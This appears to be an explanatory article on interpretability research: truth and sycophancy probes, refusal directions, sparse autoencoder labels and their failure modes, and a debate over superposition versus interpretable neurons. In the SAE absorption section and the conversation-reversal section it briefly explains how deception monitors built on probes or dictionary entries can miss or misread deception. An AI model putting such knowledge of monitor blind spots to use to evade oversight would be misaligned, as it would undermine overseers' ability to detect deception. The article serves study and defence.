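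This shows that one linear function can distinguish true from false or honest from sycophantic across the datasets, but not that the model has a shared truth feature. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for true factual statements, −1 for false ones and 0 in sycophantic conversations, while the second is 1 for honest answers, −1 for sycophantic ones and 0 elsewhere. The probe (1, 1) classifies both datasets perfectly by adding these two separate features, so there is no reason to expect it to work on a third kind of lie. Ying and colleagues' steering results are consistent with this possibility. Steering with directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while steering with the general direction made performance slightly worse.

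They also compared two ways of predicting whether a probe would transfer. The ordinary cosine between the vectors of two probes, one trained on the source dataset and one on the target, was a moderate predictor (R² = 0.56). A cosine weighted by the covariance Σ of the target activations was almost perfect (R² = 0.98):

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂).

This is the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the target data. Unlike the ordinary cosine, it doesn't depend on the choice of axes. As expected, probes with correlated outputs classify similarly. Two probes can have nearly perpendicular vectors and still classify similarly if the vectors differ mainly along directions in which the activations hardly vary. Perpendicular vectors are therefore weaker evidence of separate notions of truth than a direct test of transfer.

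Further training can change these relations. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70B model, but 0.62 after it was trained as a chat assistant. The definition of truth also matters, and *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how far a probe's boundary moves when that definition changes.

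### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Even with the model and layer fixed, a direction can change meaning within one conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B to tell factual from nonfactual answers to yes-or-no questions. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and included two examples of reversed answers. The probe now rated wrong answers to new questions as more factual than right ones. The model's accuracy on general questions also fell from 99% to 12%, so the probe may have been detecting which answer the model was expected to give.

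The researchers trained new probes on both ordinary and opposite-day examples. These probes also reversed when the researchers replayed a conversation about whether the model was conscious. On questions about that topic, such as whether the model had subjective experiences, the probes rated answers labeled nonfactual as more factual than those labeled factual. Their ratings on basic science questions changed little. A conversation about the spiritual power of chakras had a similar effect. The results were about the same whether Gemma had taken part in the conversation or the researchers had supplied a script from elsewhere.

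Fictional stories changed the ratings much less. In a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the ratings shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues think the representations change with the role the model is playing, rather than reflecting a lasting change in the information it stores.

The probes remain useful for general facts, even late in these conversations. But a high score doesn't always mean that an answer is factual, so the probes aren't a reliable basis for a lie detector. Steering is also unreliable, since the same intervention sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. The evidence comes from a small number of conversations. The steering experiments also used different token positions from the probes, so they don't show that the directions the probes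 found affect the model's answers.

### Refusal and the number of directions

Researchers disagree about the geometry behind refusal in chat models. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls refusal, based on interventions with one vector that changed whether models refused. Yao and colleagues point out that one of these interventions depends on the vector's length and another only on its direction, so the two don't test exactly the same claim. Wollschläger and colleagues later argued that refusal involves several independent directions, and even cones, which contain every combination of a few vectors with weights that are zero or positive.

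Both groups can be right about the effects of their interventions, because success along one direction doesn't rule out success along another. Suppose a later layer switches on a behavior when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. Starting from (0, 0), adding (2, 0), (0, 2) or (1, 1) switches it on. Any direction that has a positive dot product with (1, 1) will work at a high enough strength, and that is half of all directions. The layer has only one mechanism, even though (2, 0) and (0, 2) are at right angles.

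If the layer instead has two separate triggers, h₁ > 1 and h₂ > 1, adding (2, 0) still works but doesn't reveal the second trigger. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher could add (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6) together. This switches the behavior on if the layer responds to the sum, but not if it has separate triggers. The number of directions that work is therefore a poor guide to the number of mechanisms, and how the interventions combine matters more.

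Deleting a direction has similar problems. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns in its full title that "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". If h₁ and h₂ are both 2 and either one can trigger the behavior, deleting h₁ doesn't change the behavior, even though the model uses h₁. If the behavior requires both, deleting either one switches it off, and a researcher who tested only h₁ might call it the direction for that behavior. An intervention can also succeed by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use, an illusion that Makelov and colleagues described for subspace patching.

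Finding several probe directions doesn't show how many features there are either. Ying and colleagues trained a truth probe, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this. The first five directions were all at right angles to one another, and each classified truth well across all their datasets. But deleting a probe's direction doesn't necessarily delete the feature it reads. In the earlier example of "cat" and "happy", the network stores "cat" along (1, 0) and the probe for it is (1, −1). Deleting the probe's direction turns (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5), which leaves some information about "cat" that another probe can use. So the model may not have five separate representations of truth, even though probes can read it along five directions.

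If refusal turned out to involve a cone of directions, the finding that a particular direction affects refusal would still hold. But the claim that refusal depends on a single direction would be false, because "the refusal direction" would be one of many that affect it.

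## Feature labels from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns directions from a network's activations, which a person or a language model then labels, whereas a probe tests only for a property that a researcher chose in advance. Researchers adopted SAEs because features in superposition don't each have their own neuron. A label such as "Arabic script" depends on more assumptions than a probe's accuracy does, and these assumptions enter at different steps of the method.

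### How an SAE produces a label

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a long list of strengths f, one for each dictionary entry. The decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation ĥ of the activation:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one entry and usually has length 1. The approximation is a fixed vector plus a sum of these directions, each multiplied by its strength, so an SAE can describe only features that combine additively. The encoder must also detect each feature with one linear function and a threshold, so Garg and colleagues' bounds on linear accessibility apply to it.

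Training adjusts both parts to reduce the average of

|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m).

The squared error is the reconstruction loss. The other term is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. When there are more entries than dimensions, many lists of strengths can rebuild the same activation. The penalty favors those with a small total, which reflects the assumption of sparsity. Newer designs enforce sparsity differently. For example, a TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

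For example, suppose activations have two coordinates and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The encoder uses the same three vectors, each with a bias of −0.2, and b_dec is zero. For h = (2, 0.1), the encoder computes 1.8, −0.1 and −2.2, and ReLU turns these into f = (1.8, 0, 0). The decoder returns (1.8, 0). The reconstruction loss is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.18 and the total loss is 0.23.

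To label an entry after training, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and ask a person or a language model what those passages have in common. They can score the label by how well another model uses it to predict where the entry will be active in new passages. A researcher who writes one short label assumes that the entry has one meaning, although the loss does not measure meaning. A researcher who says that the label names one of the network's own features also assumes that this dictionary is the correct one among all those that would achieve a similar loss.

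### The original claims

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries and studied one with 4,096 in detail. Their main claim was that its entries were much closer to having a single meaning than the neurons were. One member of the team rated both without knowing which was which. The median score for neurons was 0, meaning the rater couldn't guess what the neuron represented. The median for dictionary entries was 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

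Arabic script was one of Bricken and colleagues' best examples. It made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one entry was active. Setting this entry to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic script. A separately trained transformer had a very similar entry, and the two entries' activations had a correlation of 0.91. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are made of such features or whether the features are just a convenient description, but they thought the match between models suggested that the features were more than an accident of one network.

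In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a far larger model. They found that a larger dictionary had entries for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. This raised hopes that a large enough dictionary would list all of a model's features.

### What changes with dictionary size

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this hope in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of units that can't be broken into smaller parts. They compared two dictionaries for a layer of GPT-2, one with 768 entries and one with 1,536. In the larger dictionary, 657 entries (43%) had no close match (cosine above 0.7) in the smaller one, including an entry that responded to the phrase "make sure".

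They then added the larger dictionary's entries to the smaller SAE one at a time. An earlier post by Bussmann and Leask, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, reports that 628 of the 657 entries without a close match improved the reconstruction, while 598 of the 879 with a close match made it worse because the SAE now counted the same information twice. The 657 new entries are about 43% of the larger dictionary, though the post's summary puts the share at about 35%. Both percentages depend on the 0.7 threshold for a close match, which Bussmann and Leask call somewhat arbitrary, but the reconstruction results are good evidence that the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

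Larger dictionaries also use several entries for concepts that smaller ones cover with one, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, an entry for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into entries for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. This isn't a problem if both levels of detail are useful, but larger dictionaries can combine concepts that the network represents separately.

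Suppose a network represents "blue" along (1, 0) and "square" along (0, 1), so a blue square has the activation (1, 1). Two dictionary entries with strength 1 rebuild it exactly, for a penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" entry along (1, 1)/√2 also rebuilds it exactly, with strength √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. The loss is therefore lower with the combined entry, even though the network represents color and shape separately. Six entries are enough to describe every combination of three colors and three shapes, but a larger dictionary can reduce the penalty by using one entry for each of the nine combinations.

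Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the 49,152 directions in a large dictionary. This SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 entries. The direction labeled "Albert Einstein" broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. When GPT-4o-mini was given the labels of the parts, it picked the original label from five options 73% of the time.

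This makes it unlikely that the original entries are indivisible. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the second SAE relied on the same assumptions of additivity and sparsity. The result also doesn't show that the model builds "Einstein" from these parts, since related features could point in similar directions.

### Labels with gaps

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that an entry can match its label on most text but be inactive on some obvious examples. They studied Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. One entry seemed to mean "starts with S", but it wasn't active on the word "short", where an entry for "short" was active instead.

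The "short" entry's direction contained a small amount of the direction a probe had found for "starts with S". Its cosine with the probe was about a fifth of the main entry's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing the "short" entry's contribution made the model much worse at identifying the first letter, but not if the researchers first removed the probe direction from the entry. The "short" entry therefore represented the initial S for this word in place of the main entry, which Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption.

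The arithmetic is the same as for the blue square. The word "short" always starts with S, so one entry can represent both facts with a penalty of 1.41λ instead of 2λ. The general entry for words starting with S can then be inactive on "short" without making the reconstruction worse.

They demonstrated absorption in a toy model with four features at right angles to one another. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only in the presence of another, the SAE merged both into the specific feature's entry, and the general feature's entry stayed off whenever the specific feature was present. The features were discrete, linear, one-dimensional and sparse, so absorption can occur even when all of these assumptions about the network's representation are true, because the loss rewards a description that differs from the true features.

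Every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested showed some absorption, and larger and sparser dictionaries tended to show more. The main risk is to monitoring, because the model could still be representing deception through a more specific entry when the entry labeled "deception" is inactive.

### Different random seeds

An SAE's dictionary also depends on the random weights it starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only these starting weights. They paired the entries of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two encoder vectors and between the two decoder vectors. The SAEs shared 30% of their entries for an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B and 42% for a layer of Pythia 160M. When they trained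 nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of one SAE's entries had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched entries still had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its cosine similarity to its paired entry in another SAE was only 0.10. An entry with a good label may therefore not appear in another training run.

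These were TopK SAEs. SAEs with the sparsity penalty described above are more consistent, and Leask and colleagues found close matches for 94% of entries when they compared dictionaries of the same size. But these SAEs can reconstruct activations less accurately. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that fewer than 1% of such an SAE's entries were unstable, compared with about 10% for a TopK SAE with similar sparsity. However, the SAE with the penalty explained 83% of the variance in the activations, while the TopK SAE explained 89%.

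Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of dictionary entries were stable, recurring in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. Deleting unstable entries damaged the model's predictions much less than deleting stable ones, even when the researchers deleted four times as many to make up for their lower activity. More training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of entries were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

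The unstable entries differed between SAEs but covered similar subspaces. For example, three entries 120° apart can rebuild the weekday circle. Turning them by 40° within the circle's plane changes each entry, but together they still cover the plane and can rebuild the circle. The researchers reproduced this effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features shared a plane. The SAEs consistently recovered the other 80 features but not these 20.

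If this explanation is correct, a claim about one unstable entry should be restated as a claim about the subspace that entry helps to cover. But the explanation may apply to only part of the instability. In GPT-2, the shared subspace had an effective size of around 60% of the available dimensions, so it was not small, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it accounts for every unstable entry.

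Agreement between SAEs also doesn't prove that they are right. The training loss favors absorption, so several SAEs could learn the same "starts with S" entry that doesn't activate on "short".

### Good scores for random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether label scores fall when a network has learned nothing. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model then labeled 100 features from each SAE. In many cases, the labels for the random and trained networks had similar scores, especially among the larger models.

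The scores fell to about chance when the researchers replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise, so that the same word no longer had a consistent vector. This helps explain why random networks had scored above chance, since a random network still processes the same word consistently and an SAE can learn an entry for that word. Entries from random networks tended to be active on one token or a few. In trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract features.

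The labels for random networks can therefore be accurate, and an entry labeled "the word *span*" may be active only on that word. But an accurate label doesn't show that the network learned a concept during training. Bricken and colleagues had earlier shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and found many single-word entries, along with others they couldn't interpret. That fits the larger gap Heap and colleagues saw in small models. Stability across seeds may be a better test, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable entries fell sharply when they replaced GPT-2 with a random network.

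Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the SAE instead. In one version, every decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These restricted SAEs scored close to ordinary ones on labels (0.87 against 0.90), on identifying a concept from a single entry (0.69 against 0.72), and on changing one fact without affecting others (0.73 against 0.72). Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features.

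A decoder direction can still change a lot in training while keeping a cosine of 0.8 with its random start. It can be the sum of 0.8 times that start and 0.6 times any direction at right angles to it. Its cosine with this second, learned direction is then 0.6, whereas unrelated directions in the 2,304 dimensions of the main model studied typically have cosines of around 0.02. Freezing the decoder completely reduced the variance explained by one type of SAE from 85% to 58%, so the learned directions clearly contribute something, even though SAEs held to the 0.8 limit did almost as well as fully trained ones on several tests.

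Their other experiment is stronger evidence against using reconstruction to judge an SAE. They generated artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at once. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and TopK recovered 43%. The SAEs mostly found the common features. The artificial data were built to satisfy additivity and sparsity, so recovery was low because the SAEs failed to identify the right dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs in general.

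### The geometry built into each design

Hindupur and colleagues argue that each SAE design assumes a particular geometry for concepts and can miss concepts that don't fit it. In a ReLU SAE, for example, an entry with encoder vector w and bias b is active when w·h + b is above zero, so it responds to every input h on one side of a flat boundary.

Suppose a network represents temperature as a position h on a line, with cold at 0, mild at 1 and hot at 2. No ReLU entry can be active for mild temperatures alone, because each entry is active on one side of a threshold, and any side that contains 1 also contains 0 or 2. A TopK SAE that keeps only the highest-scoring entry can have one that is active for mild temperatures alone. For example, if the scores are 1 − h for cold, 0.5 for mild and h − 1 for hot, each entry has the highest score at its own temperature.

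TopK instead assumes that every activation needs the same number of entries, k. A concept that occupies a line may need one entry while one that occupies six dimensions needs several, but k is the same for both. An SAE may lack an entry for a concept because of the SAE's design, even if the network represents that concept.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026), Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues tested three SAE designs on three image models and three datasets. They used one model to caption image patches and another to label the SAE features and predict their activity from the captions. Reconstruction was good in every case, with an R² between 0.89 and 0.99, but the average correlation between predicted and actual activity was only 0.02 to 0.43. Other common measures of SAE quality didn't reliably track these correlations either.

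This supports the view that good reconstruction is a poor guide to interpretability, but it isn't a direct test of the linear representation hypothesis. Some of the low scores may come from captions that left out visual details. The standard ReLU SAEs were also not very sparse, with about half of their entries active at a time. The study's scores correlated positively with human judgments, but the human survey covered only two entries.

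### What a label claims

Researchers can use the label "Arabic script" to summarize the text on which an entry was active, to predict when it will be active on new text, or to name a unit that the model uses. Evidence that the summary is accurate doesn't automatically support the prediction or the claim that the model uses such a unit.

Even a summary depends on which examples the researcher looks at. Arabic script made up only 25% of the tokens that barely activated the entry from Bricken and colleagues, but 98% of those that activated it above 5. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples would have thought the entry was more specific than it was, so the team sampled from the whole range of activations.

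The apparent meaning of a direction can also depend on the dataset used to interpret it, as Bolukbasi and colleagues showed for BERT in 2021. A change in how common a concept is can be enough to change the apparent meaning. In the data from Bricken and colleagues, 81% of the tokens that activated the entry were Arabic script. If the data had contained a tenth as much Arabic script, and the entry still responded to each kind of token at the same rate, that share would fall to about 30% (odds of about 0.43 to 1 instead of 4.3 to 1). A researcher would then have less reason to choose that label, even though the SAE and the model would be the same.

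The three uses of a label fare differently when an assumption changes:

| Revision | Summary of observed activity | Prediction on new text | Name of a unit the model uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features don't combine additively | Stands | Stands if tested | Loses its main justification |
| The concept is a curve or plane | Stands | Stands if tested | Changes to part of a larger representation |
| Features aren't sparse | Stands | Stands if tested | Loses the reason for preferring a sparse dictionary |
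| Other sizes or seeds give different entries | Stands | Stands for the original SAE | Falls if it requires a unique dictionary |
| Absorption leaves gaps | Stands for the examples examined | Narrows; silence doesn't show absence | Narrows or changes |
| Random networks get similar scores | Stands | Stands if tested | Needs evidence other than the score |
| The text changes | Stands for the original text | Needs a new test | Needs a new test |

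When Bricken and colleagues set the dictionary entry for Arabic to its maximum value, the model began to produce Arabic script. Removing the entry's contribution damaged the predictions they expected it to damage. The effects of these interventions don't depend on which dictionary is correct, but they don't show that the entry's direction is one of the model's basic units.

### Usefulness and simple baselines

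An SAE can be useful even if its dictionary isn't the only correct one. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task. Paulo and Belrose regard the features an SAE finds as a practical way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

SAEs can be useful tools for discovery. Engels and colleagues used groups of SAE entries to find the weekday circles, and Bhalla and colleagues used them to find the scale for measurement uncertainty. Neither finding requires the entries to be unique.

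The defense is weaker when the researcher already knows what to look for and has labeled examples. Chanin and colleagues compared the best SAE entry for each first letter with a logistic-regression probe, and none of the Gemma Scope SAEs matched the probe's average performance. SAEs with few active entries tended to miss words that started with the letter, while those with many tended to flag words that didn't. The probe had the advantage of learning from labeled examples, but a researcher who has such examples could use the probe instead of an SAE.

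A larger dictionary doesn't reliably solve this problem. When Leask and colleagues predicted properties such as sentiment and language from a single dictionary entry, the effect of dictionary size varied across the eight datasets. Korznikov and colleagues also cite two studies from 2025 in which sparse autoencoders underperformed on practical tasks.

In a dictionary of 73,728 entries, some may match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues suggest this may help explain why their partly random SAEs did well. A researcher who finds a "deception" entry by searching the dictionary should therefore test it on examples not used in the search, and compare it with both a simple probe and the best entry from a randomized SAE.

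Combining several training runs may also help. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled entries from different SAEs, removed near-duplicates and kept those that recurred most often. After brief further training, the resulting SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable entries. Another researcher is therefore more likely to find the same entries, although this method doesn't correct errors that all the SAEs share.

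## Superposition and the return to single neurons

Superposition was the main reason researchers turned from neurons to SAEs. Between 2020 and 2023, much of the field came to accept it as the explanation for polysemantic neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that this explanation was wrong. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, helped produce the best-known evidence for superposition and now believes that its authors misread it. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis, and other researchers have already disputed related claims. Even so, it offers a rare chance to see which individual findings survive a change of assumption.

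### Five features in two dimensions

The toy model that Elhage and colleagues published in 2022 compresses a list of n feature strengths, x, into a shorter list of m numbers, h, and then reconstructs the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W is the direction of feature i, written wᵢ. Each feature is absent with some fixed probability and otherwise has a strength between 0 and 1. Training reduces the average of

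I₁(x₁ − x′₁)² + … + Iₙ(xₙ − x′ₙ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Combining the two steps gives

x′ᵢ = ReLU((wᵢ·w₁)x₁ + … + (wᵢ·wₙ)xₙ + bᵢ).

Ideally, wᵢ·wⱼ would be zero for every pair of different features, so that none interfered with another, but this is impossible if all n features have directions and n is larger than m.

One small example has five features and two dimensions. When every feature was always present, training gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, training kept all five and spaced their directions like the corners of a pentagon.

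Suppose each direction has length 1.2 and each bias is −0.45. Then wᵢ·wⱼ is about 1.45 for a feature with itself, 0.45 for neighbors on the pentagon and −1.17 for features two corners apart. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the five sums before the bias are 1.45, 0.45, −1.17, −1.17 and 0.45. Adding the bias and applying ReLU gives (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which matches the input.

If features 1 and 3 are both present, the result is (0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0). The reconstruction misses both and includes feature 2, which is absent. Superposition is therefore useful only when features rarely occur together. Two or more of the five features occur together on about 2% of inputs if each is present 5% of the time, and on 81% if each is present half the time.

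ReLU doesn't act on the numbers in h, so they aren't neurons in the sense used here. They are more like the residual stream, which also has to carry many features in a limited number of dimensions. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) call this representational superposition and distinguish it from computation in superposition, where a layer computes more functions than it has neurons. They designed an MLP that takes m yes-or-no features and computes, for every pair, whether both are on. A hundred features make 4,950 pairs. If small errors are allowed, the number of neurons the MLP needs grows only as m^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. The MLP also works when the input features are in superposition.

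This proves that neurons can compute in superposition, but not that ordinary training makes them do so. One example, a toy model from 2025 that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, has since become doubtful. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the model's advantage to its training targets, which unintentionally mixed the inputs together. The advantage disappeared when the mixing was removed.

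### How neurons lost their reputation

A well-known polysemantic neuron is number 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. It responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers found this partly through feature visualization, which adjusts the pixels of an image to make a chosen neuron as active as possible.

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described a circuit that seemed to show how such mixtures arise. One neuron detected cars by combining windows above with wheels below. In the next layer, its signal spread into several neurons that appeared to detect dogs. They thought this let the network use fewer neurons. Cars and dogs rarely appear at the same place in an image, so later layers could recover the car from the pattern across the dog neurons.

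Suppose there are three dog neurons, each of which has the value 1 for a different breed, and a car sets all three to 1. A later neuron that computes

ReLU(n₁ + n₂ + n₃ − 2)

is 1 for the car and 0 for any one breed. The layer has stored a fourth feature in three neurons. But this is superposition of the useful kind only if some later neuron reads the combination.

Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. Bricken and colleagues described the neuron as the most natural unit of computation but not a natural unit for human understanding. In their ratings, the median neuron scored 0 on a scale that went up to 14. In the same year, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to describe the neurons in another (*Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*). By their most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

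*Curve Detectors*, another study of InceptionV1, found no meaningful second function in neurons that respond to curves at particular angles. Edges and angles activated these neurons weakly, but the study attributed this to the way the network detects curves. Together, the neurons covered all orientations, much as several SAE entries can cover the weekday circle.

### Rereading the image model

Cammarata now says nothing downstream reads the supposed car code. The dog neurons do receive the car signal, but the network has no equivalent of the neuron with the −2 threshold. Cammarata has never seen another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

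The journalist 高 (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that Cammarata's team re-examined both cases by tracing gradients and ablating parts of the car circuit. The team concluded that the "dog" neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and has two symmetrical sides, which is true of both a car seen from the front and a dog looking at the photographer. The signal then continues into later circuits that classify cars and dogs.

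These later circuits are consistent with the claim that nothing reads the car code. A car classifier can use "faces the camera" as one clue, along with wheels and windows, without reconstructing "car" from a particular pattern across the neurons. The earlier label probably came from feature visualization, which tended to produce dogs even for neurons with a more general role because InceptionV1's training data contained far more dogs than cars.

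For the cat-and-car neuron, the team constrained the synthetic images to activate the network more like real images do, and also looked at what drives the neuron strongly negative. They concluded that it detects V shapes. Foxes' pointed faces, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels drive it negative.

This label is better than one made to fit only cats and cars, because it also covers images that show neither. It would be stronger with a count of how often V shapes occur at each level of activation, like the one Bricken and colleagues made for Arabic script.

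Almost no neuron in InceptionV1's last layer was easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to architectural faults that made it hard for deep layers to learn well. With later architectural improvements but the same model size and training data, 99–100% of last-layer neurons became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes remained broadly interpretable. In smaller versions, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in larger versions different neurons responded to specific kinds.

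This shows that a network of this size doesn't have to fill its last layer with arbitrary mixtures. But the improved network's clean neurons don't prove that the original's were clean. Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and followed its least legible neurons as they developed. They came to respond to adjacent concepts as well, rather than unrelated ones, which bears more directly on the old evidence.

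Another experiment challenged the superposition account. According to 高, Cammarata reduced layer 3b of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual stream that would let information bypass it. If a shortage of space leads to superposition, the ten neurons should have come to respond to mixtures of unrelated features. Instead, one responded to curves and loops, combining the roles of ten earlier detectors for different angles, and two responded to circular shapes.

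The result counts against the idea that a network makes unrelated features share neurons whenever it runs out of neurons. It is a weaker test of the toy model, which uses superposition for rare features, because curves are common in images. The experiments with car neurons at different model sizes are more relevant to rare features.

### What counts as one job

Neurons in many current language models are more complicated than those of the original transformer. In a design called SwiGLU, each neuron has two input vectors, a gate g and an "up" vector u, and computes

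a = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h).

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU that is close to zero for very negative inputs and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. If g·h is 5, the neuron's activation is about 10 when u·h is 2 and about −10 when u·h is −2. The neuron multiplies its activation, a, by a fixed output vector w and adds the result to the residual stream. One neuron can therefore push the stream strongly in two opposite directions, and Cammarata treats each direction, or pole, separately.

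In preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles mainly do one job, though many also respond to a few related things. About 7% do two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand 2–4%. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

The 90% figure counts poles, and the figure for neurons would be lower. If a neuron's two poles were independent, 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main function at each pole, and many of those would still have two functions in total. Counting the poles separately isn't a mistake, since they have opposite effects on the residual stream, but the result doesn't mean that 90% of neurons have a single meaning.

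Whether a neuron appears to have a single meaning depends partly on how far down its range of activations a researcher looks. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. Another responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats. An automated tool also reported "unrelated jobs" for the Titanic neuron, but these were often predictions of the word "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the text before each activation.

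Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures as the result of recursive generalization. As a network trains, a neuron comes to also detect something related to what it already detects, and then something related to that. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

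This changes what "one job" means. Under the usual definition, a neuron that responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself" might well be polysemantic, because the two have no obvious property in common. Cammarata counts it as a neuron that grew in an orderly way, and argues that why things share a neuron matters more than exactly how many jobs the neuron has.

People are good at finding links after the fact. Suppose a judge would call two randomly chosen concepts related 20% of the time, and there are 50 possible intermediate concepts. If the judgments are independent, each intermediate has a 4% chance of connecting to both ends, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%. A plausible path from "iy" to another concept is therefore weak evidence unless we know that the neuron actually followed that path.

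Cammarata has watched neurons grow during training, which answers this problem well for those neurons. To support the 90% figure in the same way, researchers would need training checkpoints for a random sample of neurons, and judges who rated both real and made-up growth paths without knowing which were real.

Superposition is still possible if related concepts tend to share neurons. When two features often occur together, overlap between their directions can be helpful, because the presence of one is evidence for the other. *Signal in the Noise*, by Gong, Lai and colleagues, found that polysemantic structure transfers between language models with different architectures and training. The paper concluded that superposition in language models is not random, though it did not find the shared associations fully intelligible. This result is evidence against arbitrary packing, but it leaves open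 whether a single natural description covers everything a neuron does.

### How few activations a model needs

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion study to Cammarata's essay, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model replaces each MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero on each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

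If the loss were 2 natural-log units per token, a 2.9% increase would lower the typical probability given to the correct next token by about 6%, a modest drop given how many activations were removed. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, which supports looking mainly at strong activations when labeling it.

Sparsity of this kind doesn't show that a neuron has one meaning. A neuron could be active on 1% of tokens and still respond to two unrelated things, each on 0.5% of tokens. The result does suggest that the model doesn't spread every feature thinly across most of its neurons.

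To study meaning, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron's activations and how later parts of the network used them, then grouped activations with similar connections into modes. Most neurons had only one mode or one that was far more important than the rest. One neuron, for example, responded mainly to Colorado but had a rare mode for tornadoes. This method can group texts that look unrelated and separate texts that look similar, because it compares the connections the network uses to process them.

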